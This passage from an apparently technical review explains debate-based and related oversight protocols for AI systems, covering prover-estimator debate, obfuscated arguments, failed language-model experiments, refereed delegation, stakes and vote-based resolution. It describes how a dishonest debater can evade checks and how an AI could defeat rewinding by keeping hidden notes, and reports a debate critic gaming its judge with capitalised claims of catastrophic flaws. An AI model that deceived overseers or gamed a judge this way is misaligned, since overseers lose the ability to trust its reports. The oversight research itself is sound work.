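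In general, an honest Alice with a stable argument receives at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however Bob plays and however much computing power he has. With ρ = 4 and a depth of d = 3, that is 1/4⁴, or 1/256. This is the completeness half of the theorem, and it assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim that comes up.

The developers have to choose ρ before the debate, and honest arguments that are less stable than ρ requires go unrewarded. If they had set ρ to 2 in this example, the opening reward would be 1/16 and the last stake would still be 1. If Bob then denied the correct list, he would avoid losing 1/16 and lose only 1/64, so he would do better by lying. Alice would know that her argument was correct but would earn a quarter of what she should.

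Choosing a large ρ to be safe makes the reward very small. For an argument where every step must hold, ρ is the number of subclaims per round, so the reward shrinks about as fast as the argument grows. With 64 small groups and a reward of 1/256, Alice and Bob are no better off than if the judge had opened one group at random. The protocol saves effort only on arguments where several subclaims can fail without changing the conclusion.

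### What the theorems guarantee

The other half of the theorem, soundness, limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For any strategy she adopts, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average reward to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can make smaller by doing more computation. If Alice answers 70% of questions correctly, she gets at most 0.7/256 plus the margin, compared with 1/256 for an Alice who is always right. This half does not need stable arguments or subclaims that anyone can answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for usefulness and not for safety. If it fails, the protocol may leave a true answer unrewarded, but it will not reward a lie.

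Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two halves to show that, when both debaters have settled on good strategies, Alice answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly if she can answer all the subclaims for 99% of questions and the arguments are stable for 99%. The result is for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. Alice has to commit first because the proof constructs Bob's strategy by playing a fixed Alice against herself, so it doesn't cover an Alice who adapts to Bob. For training, they recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against an opponent who has caught up with her.

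Bob's computation is the largest practical obstacle. The bound on the size of his strategy is proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims per round and n is the length of the question. The bound is exponential in q because Bob keeps a probability for every combination of answers, and there are 16 combinations for four subclaims and about a million for 20. For the drug example, with η set to a tenth of 1/256, the formula gives about a trillion times the length of the question, not counting a constant factor that the theorem leaves out. Using eight subclaims per round instead of four would multiply this by about 8,000. These are upper limits from a proof, and a real Bob may need far less, but they are still a reason to keep q small. The theorem treats q as a constant.

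The proof also doesn't provide a way to find Bob's strategy. It shows only that a fairly small one exists, using a procedure called online gradient descent that adjusts his probabilities each time Alice could distinguish them from the truth. Each adjustment requires knowing the truth, so nobody can run the procedure on questions whose answers are unknown. Training would have to find such a strategy from the rewards alone.

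These guarantees apply to averages over questions, and they guarantee little about any single debate. In the example with the missing patient, an Alice who lies and bets only in the last round comes out ahead 63 times out of 64, but her rare losses are large enough to cancel out her gains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the payoff is only imperfectly correlated with being right, and see this kind of averaging as probably unavoidable.

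They also point out that Alice's average reward will fall below a known threshold if training has not worked, so developers can use it to check. But because some losses are rare and large, it takes many debates to measure the average accurately. With the bets in the table, it takes about 4,000 debates to distinguish a difference of 1/256 from chance at the usual two standard errors.

The last round depends on the judge being right about the evidence. A reader on the forum asked what would happen if human judges were systematically biased, for example if they found claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to make the judge's answers contradict one another. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that such a bias could break the method, and that fixing it might take protocols designed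 for particular kinds of error. In the drug trial, the judge's reading of three or four files is about as reliable as human judgement gets. But if a subclaim depends on what happened to a dropout after the last entry in the file, Bob does best by matching his probability to the judge's likely guess.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The rules that Brown-Cohen and Irving summarised in June 2025 let Bob's probability for each subclaim depend on the answers drawn for the earlier ones. Barnes and Christiano proposed something similar in 2020 for a debater who knows that two claims can't both be true, but not which is false. Such a debater can say that the first is 50% likely and that the second is impossible if the first is true.

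It fails when Alice may then bet on one of those conditional probabilities. Suppose the list of 200 patients is split into two halves, and Bob correctly says that exactly one contains the mistake and that each is equally likely to be that one. If the program draws "correct" for the first half, his price for the second becomes 0. But the draw doesn't depend on the real files, and the second half is in fact correct half the time. Even without knowing where the mistake is, Alice can buy at 0 and gain 0.5 on average. If the program draws "wrong" for the first half, the price of the second becomes 1, and she can sell it for the same expected gain.

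Bob could protect himself by giving each half a probability of 0.5 whatever the program draws. By those estimates, both halves would be correct a quarter of the time, so to stay consistent he would have to give a 0.25 chance to a list he knows is wrong.

In the corrected proof, the subclaim Alice picks gets its probability from Bob's whole set of combinations. In this example, that probability is 0.5 for either half, whatever the program drew, so Alice has nothing to gain.

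This repair needs a stricter condition on honest arguments. The 2025 version required errors to shrink from the subclaims to the claim, and counted only errors that stayed small whatever the earlier answers were. Under the new rules, Bob can make several subclaims fail together. If a claim needs two out of three subclaims, and each independently fails 10% of the time, the claim fails 2.8% of the time. If Bob makes the subclaims fail in pairs, the claim fails 15% of the time, although each subclaim still fails only 10% of the time. The corrected condition assumes the worst such arrangement, which makes ρ equal to 1.5 here. The stakes grow by that factor, whereas the growth factor in the earlier rules depended on two numbers.

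### Barnes's doubts

Barnes, whose experiments had revealed the problem, was impressed by the technical work in the 2025 version and thought that formalising the problem well enough to prove anything was a big accomplishment. But she did not think the work should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. She found the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and believed the authors would change it. The 2026 version has the same title, though its abstract describes the protocol as mitigating the problem.

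She thought obfuscated arguments might turn out not to matter if they rarely come up, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because there is usually a short, stable argument for anything the debaters know. The honest debaters in her experiments, she thought, may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thought it was easy to find counterexamples, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without any translated examples. Obfuscated arguments might also not matter if a protocol can tell whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. In the RSA-2048 example, they could find a mistake in the proof about the test because they have mathematical concepts that let them judge each lemma quickly, but they have no such concepts for ranges of possible factors.

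Irving agreed, and added that later scalable oversight experiments had been too small in various ways to detect the problem. He said his team at the UK's AI Security Institute hoped to run more debates with people and build data sets that test for obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage with a question in depth. She also wanted to know whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, not only whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

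Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on related problems, questioned Barnes's main point. He thought it should be news to most people who know about obfuscated arguments that they threaten only completeness, not soundness. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. A protocol can easily avoid being fooled if it ignores every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is doing this without also rejecting long, correct arguments that look the same, and she did not think the new protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post.

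The disagreement is therefore about how many true claims have stable arguments, and no theorem settles that. Barnes noted that the 2025 condition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected version admits such arguments, since ρ can be as large as the number of subclaims. But the honest reward is then as small as in the drug example, so her objection now applies to the size of the training signal. Pfau suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by asking whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. Debaters would have to argue about what makes a proof natural, and he was unsure what would count as independent evidence for that.

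### Attempts with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first complete implementation of prover-estimator debate with language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The main claim in each debate was that a particular answer was correct. The prover split this claim into subclaims and chose which one to pursue, and the estimator gave each subclaim a probability. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the final claim several times, and the majority verdict was used.

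Both debaters started as copies of a very small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. The researchers updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth, following the advice that the prover should commit first. They departed from the original protocol, which uses outside judgement only in the last round, by training the estimator directly on the Brier score with the stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims.

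The training did not work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend, and the prover's reward was mostly negative. The prover barely changed from its starting model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate from the three-billion version, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave them all probabilities near 0.5, although it had access to the passage.

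Guan and Hou conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training can teach, and that the failure is not merely a matter of scale. Their experiment is weak evidence for that, because the theory assumes a prover that can break a claim into relevant parts and answer them, and these models could not do so before training. They list the small models, shallow debates and lack of supervision for the subclaims as limitations. They also didn't test obfuscation, because none of the debates contained a deliberately hidden flaw. The experiment does show that the protocol will not teach a model to make sensible subclaims if it can't already do so.

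They propose to separate the problems next time. They would first check that the judge's verdicts on final claims are stable, then collect a clean set of subclaims and train the estimator on them until it is well calibrated. They would train the prover and estimator against each other only after that, and would leave hidden flaws to the end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested getting the probabilities from the model's own computations, either by sampling several answers or by reading the probability it assigns to the word "true".

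Larger experiments have used simpler rules. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Brown-Cohen co-wrote, put no prices on subclaims in its mathematics debates. Training with these debates recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by training on an AI judge's verdicts instead of the known answers. But the critic learned to write in capitals and to insist that there was a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw, and in preliminary runs accuracy collapsed until the researchers limited the length of its criticism. An estimator would gain nothing from such language before the last round, because it would lose by setting a price too low, however forcefully it defended that price. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that tested similar proposer-and-critic debates in 2026, lists protocols that split a problem into subclaims among the things it wants to study next.

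## How much a verdict may depend on one piece of evidence

Prover-estimator debate rewards an honest Alice properly only if small errors in her subclaims cannot change her conclusion by much, and the number ρ sets the limit on that change. Li and colleagues use ρ more directly in their October 2026 protocol, where Bob can win a debate by showing that Alice's argument depends too heavily on a few pieces of evidence.

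### Ninety-nine studies

Suppose both sides agree that the judge should believe a claim about the drug if most published studies of it are sound and support the claim. There are 99 studies, and Alice says that 66 of them meet that standard. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so Alice has miscounted at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of finding an error. Sixteen random picks will find one at least 99% of the time.

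Suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 studies support the claim. If just one of those 50 is miscounted, the majority disappears, and a judge who checks one at random would find the error only 2% of the time. To be sure, the judge has to check all 50.

If Alice counts k studies in favour, her claim of a majority is false only if she has miscounted at least k − 49 of them. The value of ρ is k ÷ (k − 49), which is one divided by the chance that a study picked at random from those k was miscounted.

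| Studies Alice counts in favour | Errors needed to overturn the majority | Chance that one random pick finds an error | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 75 | 26 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The worst case is an argument in which every step must hold, which for 99 subclaims gives a ρ of 99.

An exact count has the same weakness. When the agent in the drug trial says that exactly 20 of 200 patients relapsed, one misread file makes the statement false, so ρ is 200. Looser claims are easier to defend. "No more than 25 patients relapsed" is false only if the agent missed at least six relapses among the 180 patients it counted as healthy, so ρ is 30. If the judge only wants to know whether fewer patients relapsed on the drug than the 40 on the placebo, the agent's claim that fewer did is false only if it missed at least 20 relapses,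 and ρ falls to 9. The judge could then expose a false claim 99% of the time by checking the files of 40 of those 180 patients, chosen at random.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to demand stability when people have to make fuzzy judgements. They compare this to the sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers drop each study in turn and see how far the conclusion moves. Li and colleagues add that one should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgement at every step but whose conclusion changes with a single piece of evidence. Such an argument may still be correct, and a protocol that demands stability will not reward it.

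### The formal definition

Suppose the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. A decomposition is ρ-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε, no matter how the errors are correlated.

Researchers who study how many questions an algorithm has to ask already had an equivalent measure, called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if they all flip together, flip the conclusion. Any 17 of Alice's 66 studies form a sensitive block. Each sensitive block B receives a weight w_B, and the fractional block sensitivity is the solution to a linear program, which is a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under linear limits:

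Maximise the sum of w_B over all sensitive blocks B, where

- every w_B is at least 0, and
- for each subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1.

These weights describe the best way to hide errors. Let w_B × ε be the probability that exactly the subclaims in B are wrong. The second condition then means that each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The conclusion is wrong with probability ε times the sum of the weights, so the largest possible sum is the smallest ρ for which the decomposition is stable. For the 66 studies, we can arrange them in a circle and give a weight of 1/17 to each run of 17 neighbours. There are 66 such runs and each study belongs to 17 of them, so the conditions hold and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9.

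Every linear program of this kind has a dual, a second problem with the same solution value. The dual here puts a weight t_i on each subclaim i instead of on each block:

Minimise the sum of t_i over all subclaims, where

- every t_i is at least 0, and
- the weights inside each sensitive block add up to at least 1.

Bob uses the dual weights to decide where to look, picking each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. In the example, he gives a weight of 1/17 to each of the 66 studies and 0 to the other 33. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so the weights in each block add up to at least 1. The total weight is again 66/17.

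The weights can differ. Suppose the judge will accept the agent's count if the trial's patient list is genuine and at least two of three readers confirm the dropouts' outcomes. The list alone can overturn the conclusion, so it gets a weight of 1, and each reader gets 1/2. The weights total 2.5, so Bob should check the list 40% of the time and each reader 20% of the time.

### A debate with one random choice per level

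Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule for combining answers, the largest ρ allowed and the number of levels d.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into subclaims and answers each of them. If the rule does not turn these answers into the answer she is defending, she loses.
3. Bob solves the dual for Alice's answers. If the total weight is more than ρ, Alice loses because her argument is too sensitive.
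4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using the dual weights. Alice has to defend her answer to it, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After d levels, the judge answers the subclaim that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

Li and colleagues prove that Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d if her first answer is false. At the first level, her answers to the subclaims have to combine into that false answer, so some of them are wrong, and correcting those would flip the conclusion. The wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block. Their dual weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob's random pick is a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend that false answer at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. After d levels, the probability that she has already lost or is still defending a false answer,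 which the judge will reject, is at least 1/ρ^d.

With 99 subclaims at each split, three levels and a ρ of 4, Alice loses at least one debate in 64 on average if she lies. About 293 independent debates are enough to catch her 99% of the time, and the judge answers one question in each. The doubly-efficient protocol of 2023 would need only one question to the judge in total, but its debaters would have to work through the full tree of subclaims, which has 970,299 leaves. In this protocol, Alice answers only 297 subclaims per debate.

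Bob has a much easier job than in the older forms of narrowing, because he only has to understand the structure of the argument. Alice cannot gain by hiding a flaw where neither of them can find it, since the proof does not depend on Bob knowing where the flaw is. However, one debate reveals little, because a lying Alice may win 63 times out of 64.

An honest Alice wins every time if she can answer all the subclaims, her argument is stable enough and the judge makes no mistakes. The judge's mistakes matter when the developers repeat the debate and treat a single loss as proof of a lie. If the judge misreads 1% of the final claims, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 293 debates about 95% of the time. The developers would instead have to compare how often she loses with how often the judge errs, which takes more debates and a good estimate of the judge's error rate.

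Prover-estimator debate covers the same class of stable arguments, but its guarantees hold only on average and only if Alice commits first. In the October protocol, the guarantee holds for each question separately, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, although their paper contains no experiments.

### Claims that are too close to call

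Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better if human judgement is a black box, so that the only way to learn what the judge thinks about a question is to ask. Their proof favours the checker, which combines the judge with an honest Bob, by letting it see the whole tree of subclaims and choose each question in light of the earlier answers. They assume that every leaf has a different question, since otherwise one answer could settle many leaves.

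Suppose the checker asks m questions and the sensitivity is ρ at every split. The proof starts from one set of judge's answers and constructs a second set that reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting the claim by at most m/ρ^d. The weights w_B spread possible errors so thinly over the leaves that, however the checker chooses its questions, some sensitive block receives on average at most 1/ρ^d of them. The proof flips the judge's answers in that block, and the checker can detect the change only by asking about one of them.

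A checker therefore needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d questions to be right 99% of the time in both cases. For a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 63 questions. The protocol uses 293, which is less than five times as many.

This result makes finely balanced empirical claims hard to settle. If the studies split 50 to 49, a checker that relies on the vote count has to examine at least 49 studies to be right 99% of the time, whatever the rules. With ρ limited to 4, the protocol cannot reward the right answer either. Alice loses if she says there is a majority, because one miscounted study would overturn that claim. To say there is no majority, she has to claim that 50 studies fail to support the drug, which one miscounted study would also overturn.

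The proof applies only to a given tree of subclaims, so Alice may be able to find a more stable argument for the same claim. For example, a pooled estimate of the effect, unlike a vote count, accounts for each study's size and the strength of its effect, and it may be far from its threshold even when the vote count is close. The developers can also ask a looser question, as with the relapse counts.

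The remaining possibility is to stop treating human judgement as a black box. Some classical results about interactive proofs are much stronger because the verifier can use the calculation's internal workings. Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods will carry over, because someone would essentially have to read the code that implements a person's judgement. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would help.

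### Studies that share a flaw

A majority of 66 studies out of 99 is less convincing if they all make the same mistake. The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate proposes making an unstable argument stable by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. It warns that the protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent, and that safety depends on that independence if anyone uses the votes.

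*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a 2026 forum post, describes what happens when pieces of evidence are not independent. Suppose a vote combines 99 pieces of evidence, each wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than once in 10^70 votes. If all 99 rely on one source that is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is also wrong 1% of the time, and adding more evidence from that source does not help. Each piece is wrong 1% of the time in both cases, so a judge who checks pieces one at a time can't tell the cases apart.

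The post's author does not work on debate protocols and asked readers to check the probability arguments. The main argument is sound, but the post wrongly calls a blind spot that affects all the evidence the worst case. If only 50 of the 99 pieces fail at a time, each piece can take part in about half of the failures, so the majority can be wrong 1.98% of the time even though each piece is wrong only 1% of the time. Weak correlation also matters. By the inequality the post uses, a correlation of 0.01 between the errors of any two pieces allows a large vote to fail about once in 2,400 times.

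The corrected definition of stability already lets errors coincide in any way, so the objection does not defeat it. For a unanimous vote of 99, ρ is 1.98, so an error rate of 1% in the evidence can become at most 1.98% in the conclusion, which matches the worst case above. For any rule that depends on its subclaims, ρ cannot be less than 1, because all the subclaims in a sensitive block might fail together. The 2025 version required a ρ below 1 and relied on the votes being independent to achieve it.

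But stability covers only the step from the subclaims to the claim, and a shared flaw can enter elsewhere. Suppose all 66 of Alice's studies left out patients who stopped taking the drug. What happens depends on the wording of the subclaims and on the judge:

- If each subclaim says that a study is sound, and the judge can recognise the flaw, Alice has misstated all 66. Bob's first pick exposes her.
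- If the judge cannot recognise the flaw, they will approve every study that Bob picks, and 293 debates will produce 293 wins for Alice.
- If each subclaim says only that a study reports fewer relapses on the drug, all 66 subclaims are true. The mistake is in the rule that a majority of such reports establishes the claim, which everyone accepted before the debate began.

Alice could add a subclaim that the studies share no source of error. The conclusion would need both this subclaim and the majority, so ρ would rise from 3.9 to 4.9 and Bob would pick the new subclaim about one time in five. But the judge would find the subclaim hard to check, because opening one study does not show what it shares with the others.

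The post suggests a partial defence. If the developers can use many past debates with the same prover to estimate the correlation between errors, they can calculate the worst failure rate and refuse to rely on a vote when that rate is too high. This requires a long record of debates with checked answers, and the author points out that a patient adversary could build up a clean record before cheating.

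### Proofs without an opponent

In the October protocol, Bob solves a linear program and makes a random choice, both of which a computer could do. Several papers from 2026 examine whether the opponent is necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate assumes two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. It uses a single prover that tries to convince a verifier of the result of a calculation that consults an oracle at some steps.

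An earlier theorem rules this out for calculations in general, because if the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore require the calculation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. One of their protocols works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the calculation and records every question to the oracle and every answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it cannot change the record later.
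2. It proves, using standard cryptographic methods, that the calculation gives the claimed result when it uses the recorded answers.
3. The verifier asks to see a few randomly chosen entries, in proportion to 1/ε, and puts those questions to the oracle itself.

If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, so a random sample will probably contain a wrong answer. With 66 of 99 studies in favour, changing any 16 answers would not change the result, so if the result is false, a randomly chosen answer has at least a 17% chance of being wrong. The dual weights raise this minimum to 26% by letting Bob skip the 33 studies that Alice did not count. Li and colleagues describe robustness as the special case of bounded fractional block sensitivity in which every subclaim has the same weight.

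The single-prover method needs a calculation fully specified in advance, whereas debaters can split a claim as they go. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and what to do when the verifier has no description of the task. They also have a protocol that needs only one question to the oracle and no robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. A database can be put into that form, but nobody has shown that human judgement can.

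The prover's cryptographic fingerprint prevents it from adapting its answers to the verifier's questions. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, 2026) prevent such adaptation by restoring the AI system to a saved state before each question, so that it cannot remember the others. Cross-examination with copies works on the same principle, and both methods fail if the system can keep notes somewhere the verifier does not restore.

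Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on the digit images from the 2018 debate experiment. A classifier was given many random views of an image, each showing six pixels, and the calculation determined whether most views supported a given digit. For totals ranging from 256 to 67 million views, the verifier queried the classifier only 74 to 80 times, with about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result.

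The researchers call this a proof of concept. They selected 50 images for which the vote was not close, and they note that the verifier could have estimated such a vote by sampling about as many views without a prover. The protocol is useful when the calculation processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions. The experiment tested neither case. On the largest examples, where looking up an answer took almost no computing time, the prover also needed about 60 times as much computing time as the calculation itself.

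Signatures offer a way to handle results that are not robust. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), the oracle digitally signs each answer, and anyone can check the signature without asking the oracle again. For example, a laboratory would sign its test results, and a physician would sign their judgements. The prover then shows that its calculation uses only signed answers, so the verifier needs neither an honest opponent nor a stable argument. If the clinics had signed each of the 200 patients' outcomes, the agent could prove an exact count of relapses, for which ρ is 200.

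Chiesa and colleagues mainly aim to protect privacy. They prove that a verifier generally cannot check a claim that depends on an oracle without learning about the confidential data behind it, but that signed answers let the verifier do so. With this scheme, a judge who cannot repeat an experiment can confirm that the results came from the laboratory and that nobody altered them afterwards. The judge still has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results, and a mistaken record can also have a valid signature.

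### Formal proof for the brittle steps

Developers could combine debate with computer-checked proof, dividing the work by how much error each step can tolerate. A proof checker such as Lean would handle brittle arguments, in which one mistake invalidates the conclusion, and debate would handle noisy ones that rest on human judgement. A proof checker can examine every step with little computation, even in a long chain with a large ρ, but it cannot tell whether a patient's file describes a relapse.

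In the trial, a program could prove that the agent's code computes the relapse rate correctly from the table of outcomes. The debaters would then have to argue about whether the entries in the table match the files, whether patients who stopped taking the drug belong in it, and whether the formal statement means what the judge thinks it means. If the statement defines "relapse" in a way that excludes the dropouts, the checker will accept a valid proof even though the rate is wrong.

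## Deposits, staked votes and payment by comparison with other reports

A judge who only wants to know what the agent's code returns doesn't need a formal proof of every analysis, which would be slow to write. Two parties can run the code, and the judge needs to look closer only if their results differ. Each party can also put down a deposit that it loses if it is judged wrong. Whether the deposit keeps the parties honest depends on how that judgment is made, which may be by a re-run, a vote or comparison with another party's report.

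### Re-executing one step

*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes a client that lacks the computing power to run a program and gives it to several servers instead. The client always gets the right answer if even one server is honest. When two servers disagree, a referee, who can be the client, makes them narrow the disagreement to a single step and then carries out that step itself. Debaters can narrow a dispute about the agent's statistical analysis in the same way.

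*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes Truebit, a payment system built around this idea. Strangers do computing work for a fee, and other strangers can challenge their answers. Ethereum, a network of computers that jointly keep a public ledger, acts as referee but can run only very small computations.

1. The solver puts down a deposit and posts an answer. If nobody challenges it, the answer stands.
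2. If somebody does, the solver posts short fingerprints of the computer's complete state at, say, ten evenly spaced moments in the computation.
3. The challenger names the first fingerprint that differs from its own.
4. They do the same with the stretch just before that moment, and continue until a single step is left.
5. The network carries out that step. Either the solver pays for the wrong answer, or the challenger pays for the false alarm. A party that misses a deadline loses immediately.

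With ten fingerprints per round, a program with a million steps takes six rounds.

Disputes about some computations can be settled in two moves. Suppose the solver says that a table of outcomes contains 20 relapses, and the challenger posts a running total for every row, ending at 21. The solver must then point to a row where the running total is wrong, and the network checks that row with one addition.

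This settles what a program returns for a given input. Like any re-run, it can't show that the agent's code leaves out the dropouts, because honest parties who run the same code will get the same result and have nothing to dispute.

### Verde and identical results

Few clients could repeat the training of a language model, either. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to this case. Both parties train the same model on the same data and save fingerprints along the way. If their final models differ, the referee finds the first training step where they diverged. The parties then break that step into basic operations, such as matrix multiplications, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree. The referee may have to carry out that operation itself, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

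Taking a fingerprint after every training step would be slow, so the parties save a limited number and repeat only the disputed stretch, taking fingerprints more often. If they save 20 fingerprints at each level, each party repeats less than 6% of the training. For a model with eight billion parameters, this takes a few hundred gigabytes of storage.

The procedure depends on two honest parties getting exactly the same numbers, but on different hardware they often don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. A machine that keeps three digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Graphics processors split long sums among parallel threads, and different processors split them differently. One changed digit gives a completely different fingerprint, so the referee would see a dispute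 between two honest parties and rule against one of them.

Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps, which fixes the order of additions wherever it affects the result. Training a Llama model with one billion parameters took 67% longer with RepOps on a large graphics processor and 374% longer on a small one. The library supported only one processor at a time and one number format, whereas developers train large models on many processors at once. Arun and colleagues estimate that the whole scheme takes less than ten times as much computing as the original computation. A cryptographic proof of the same computation would take at least 10,000 times as much.

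If the referee accepted small differences instead, a dishonest party could let them add up over a long computation, just as a liar can with small errors in stated probabilities.

The other assumption is that at least one party is honest. If both are dishonest, the referee proves one of them wrong and accepts the other's wrong result. Arun and colleagues therefore want parties that are unlikely to collude or share faults, as they might if they used the same data centre. Teutsch and Reitwießner think it is unrealistic to rely on an honest party in a large public system, because checking costs money.

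### How large a stake deters a lie

Suppose nobody challenges the agent, but the developers re-run a random share a of its reports. A re-run exposes a lie with probability w. An undetected lie gains the agent G, and a detected one costs it the stake S. An agent that lies therefore expects

(1 − aw) × G − aw × S = G − aw(G + S).

If an honest report gains and loses nothing, honesty pays at least as well as lying when

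a ≥ G ÷ (w(G + S)).

If the gain from an undetected lie is 1 and the stake is 9, the developers have to re-run 10% of reports when a re-run always exposes a lie, and 20% when it does so half the time.

| Stake, for a gain of 1 | Re-runs needed if w = 1 | Re-runs needed if w = 0.5 | Re-runs needed if w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 in 20 | All | Even re-running all is not enough |
| 9 | 10% | 20% | All |
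| 99 | 1% | 2% | 10% |

A large stake can make up for rare re-runs, but not for re-runs that cannot detect the lie. If the agent made up the output of its code, the probability w that a re-run detects the lie is close to 1. If it prepared the table of outcomes dishonestly and the re-run starts from that table, w is zero and no stake is large enough to deter the lie.

Re-runs can also contradict an honest report. If this happens with probability f, an honest agent loses afS on average, and the developers have to re-run at least G ÷ (w(G + S) − fS) of the reports. With a gain of 1, a stake of 9, w at 0.5 and f at 0.05, the share rises from 20% to 22%. The honest agent loses its stake about once in 91 reports, an average of 0.10 per report. A higher stake reduces the number of re-runs needed but not the honest agent's average loss. With a stake of 99, the developers need to re-run only 2.2%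 of reports, but the honest agent loses 99 about once in 900 reports, an average of 0.11 per report.

Two identical machines running the same code should almost never disagree, so f can be close to zero for computations. It is much larger when the check is a new clinical trial. Suppose the agent loses its stake unless a second trial of the same size finds a statistically significant benefit at the usual 5% level. If the drug halves relapse from 20% to 10%, a trial with 200 patients in each group will fail to show this about one time in five. With a stake of 9, the developers would then need to repeat about 16% of trials, and an honest agent would lose 0.28 per report on average, more than a quarter of what a successful liar gains. If the drug reduces relapse by only a fifth, the trial will fail about 82% of the time.

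Truebit also needs people to check the answers. Teutsch and Reitwießner point out that checkers paid a fixed fee can collect it without looking, and checkers paid only for finding errors stop looking once errors become rare. Truebit therefore forces solvers to submit a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks and pays a jackpot to whoever reports it. If checking a task costs $5, the jackpot has to be at least $5,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that checking fees would be 5 to 50 times the cost of the task itself.

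Deposits have to exceed the expected jackpot, because otherwise one person could profit by posing as both solver and challenger. With a deposit of 10 units of currency and an expected jackpot of 1,000, they could submit a wrong answer, report it themselves and expect to gain 990.

A debate critic faces a similar problem when the agent becomes honest, because the critic can no longer win by finding errors. Developers could occasionally remove a relapse from the agent's list without telling the critic, so that the critic still has a reason to look for errors.

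### Votes on facts that nobody can re-run

Deposits and challenge periods can also cover claims about the world, but a re-run can't settle disputes about those claims, so something else has to. Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, mostly leaves this to a service called UMA.

1. Somebody proposes an answer and puts down a bond, which CoinDesk (2025) gives as $750.
2. Others have between two hours and two days to dispute it. If nobody does, the answer becomes final.
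3. A first dispute may only restart the process. If the dispute continues, people who hold UMA's digital tokens vote, with more weight for those who hold more tokens. Voters who end up in the minority pay a penalty.

Most answers never reach a vote. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or about 1%.

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine and the United States would reach a minerals deal before April, with about $7 million in trading. There was no deal, but somebody proposed "yes", others disputed it, and the vote confirmed "yes". CoinDesk reports that many users suspected a large token holder of swinging the vote. Polymarket said the market had settled too soon, but that this was not a market failure and did not warrant refunds.

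The bond didn't help here because the vote decided who lost it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that the winning vote defines the correct answer in such a system, so there is no independent check if somebody controls the vote. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, reports that the five largest UMA wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest held more than 65%, enough to pass a decision.

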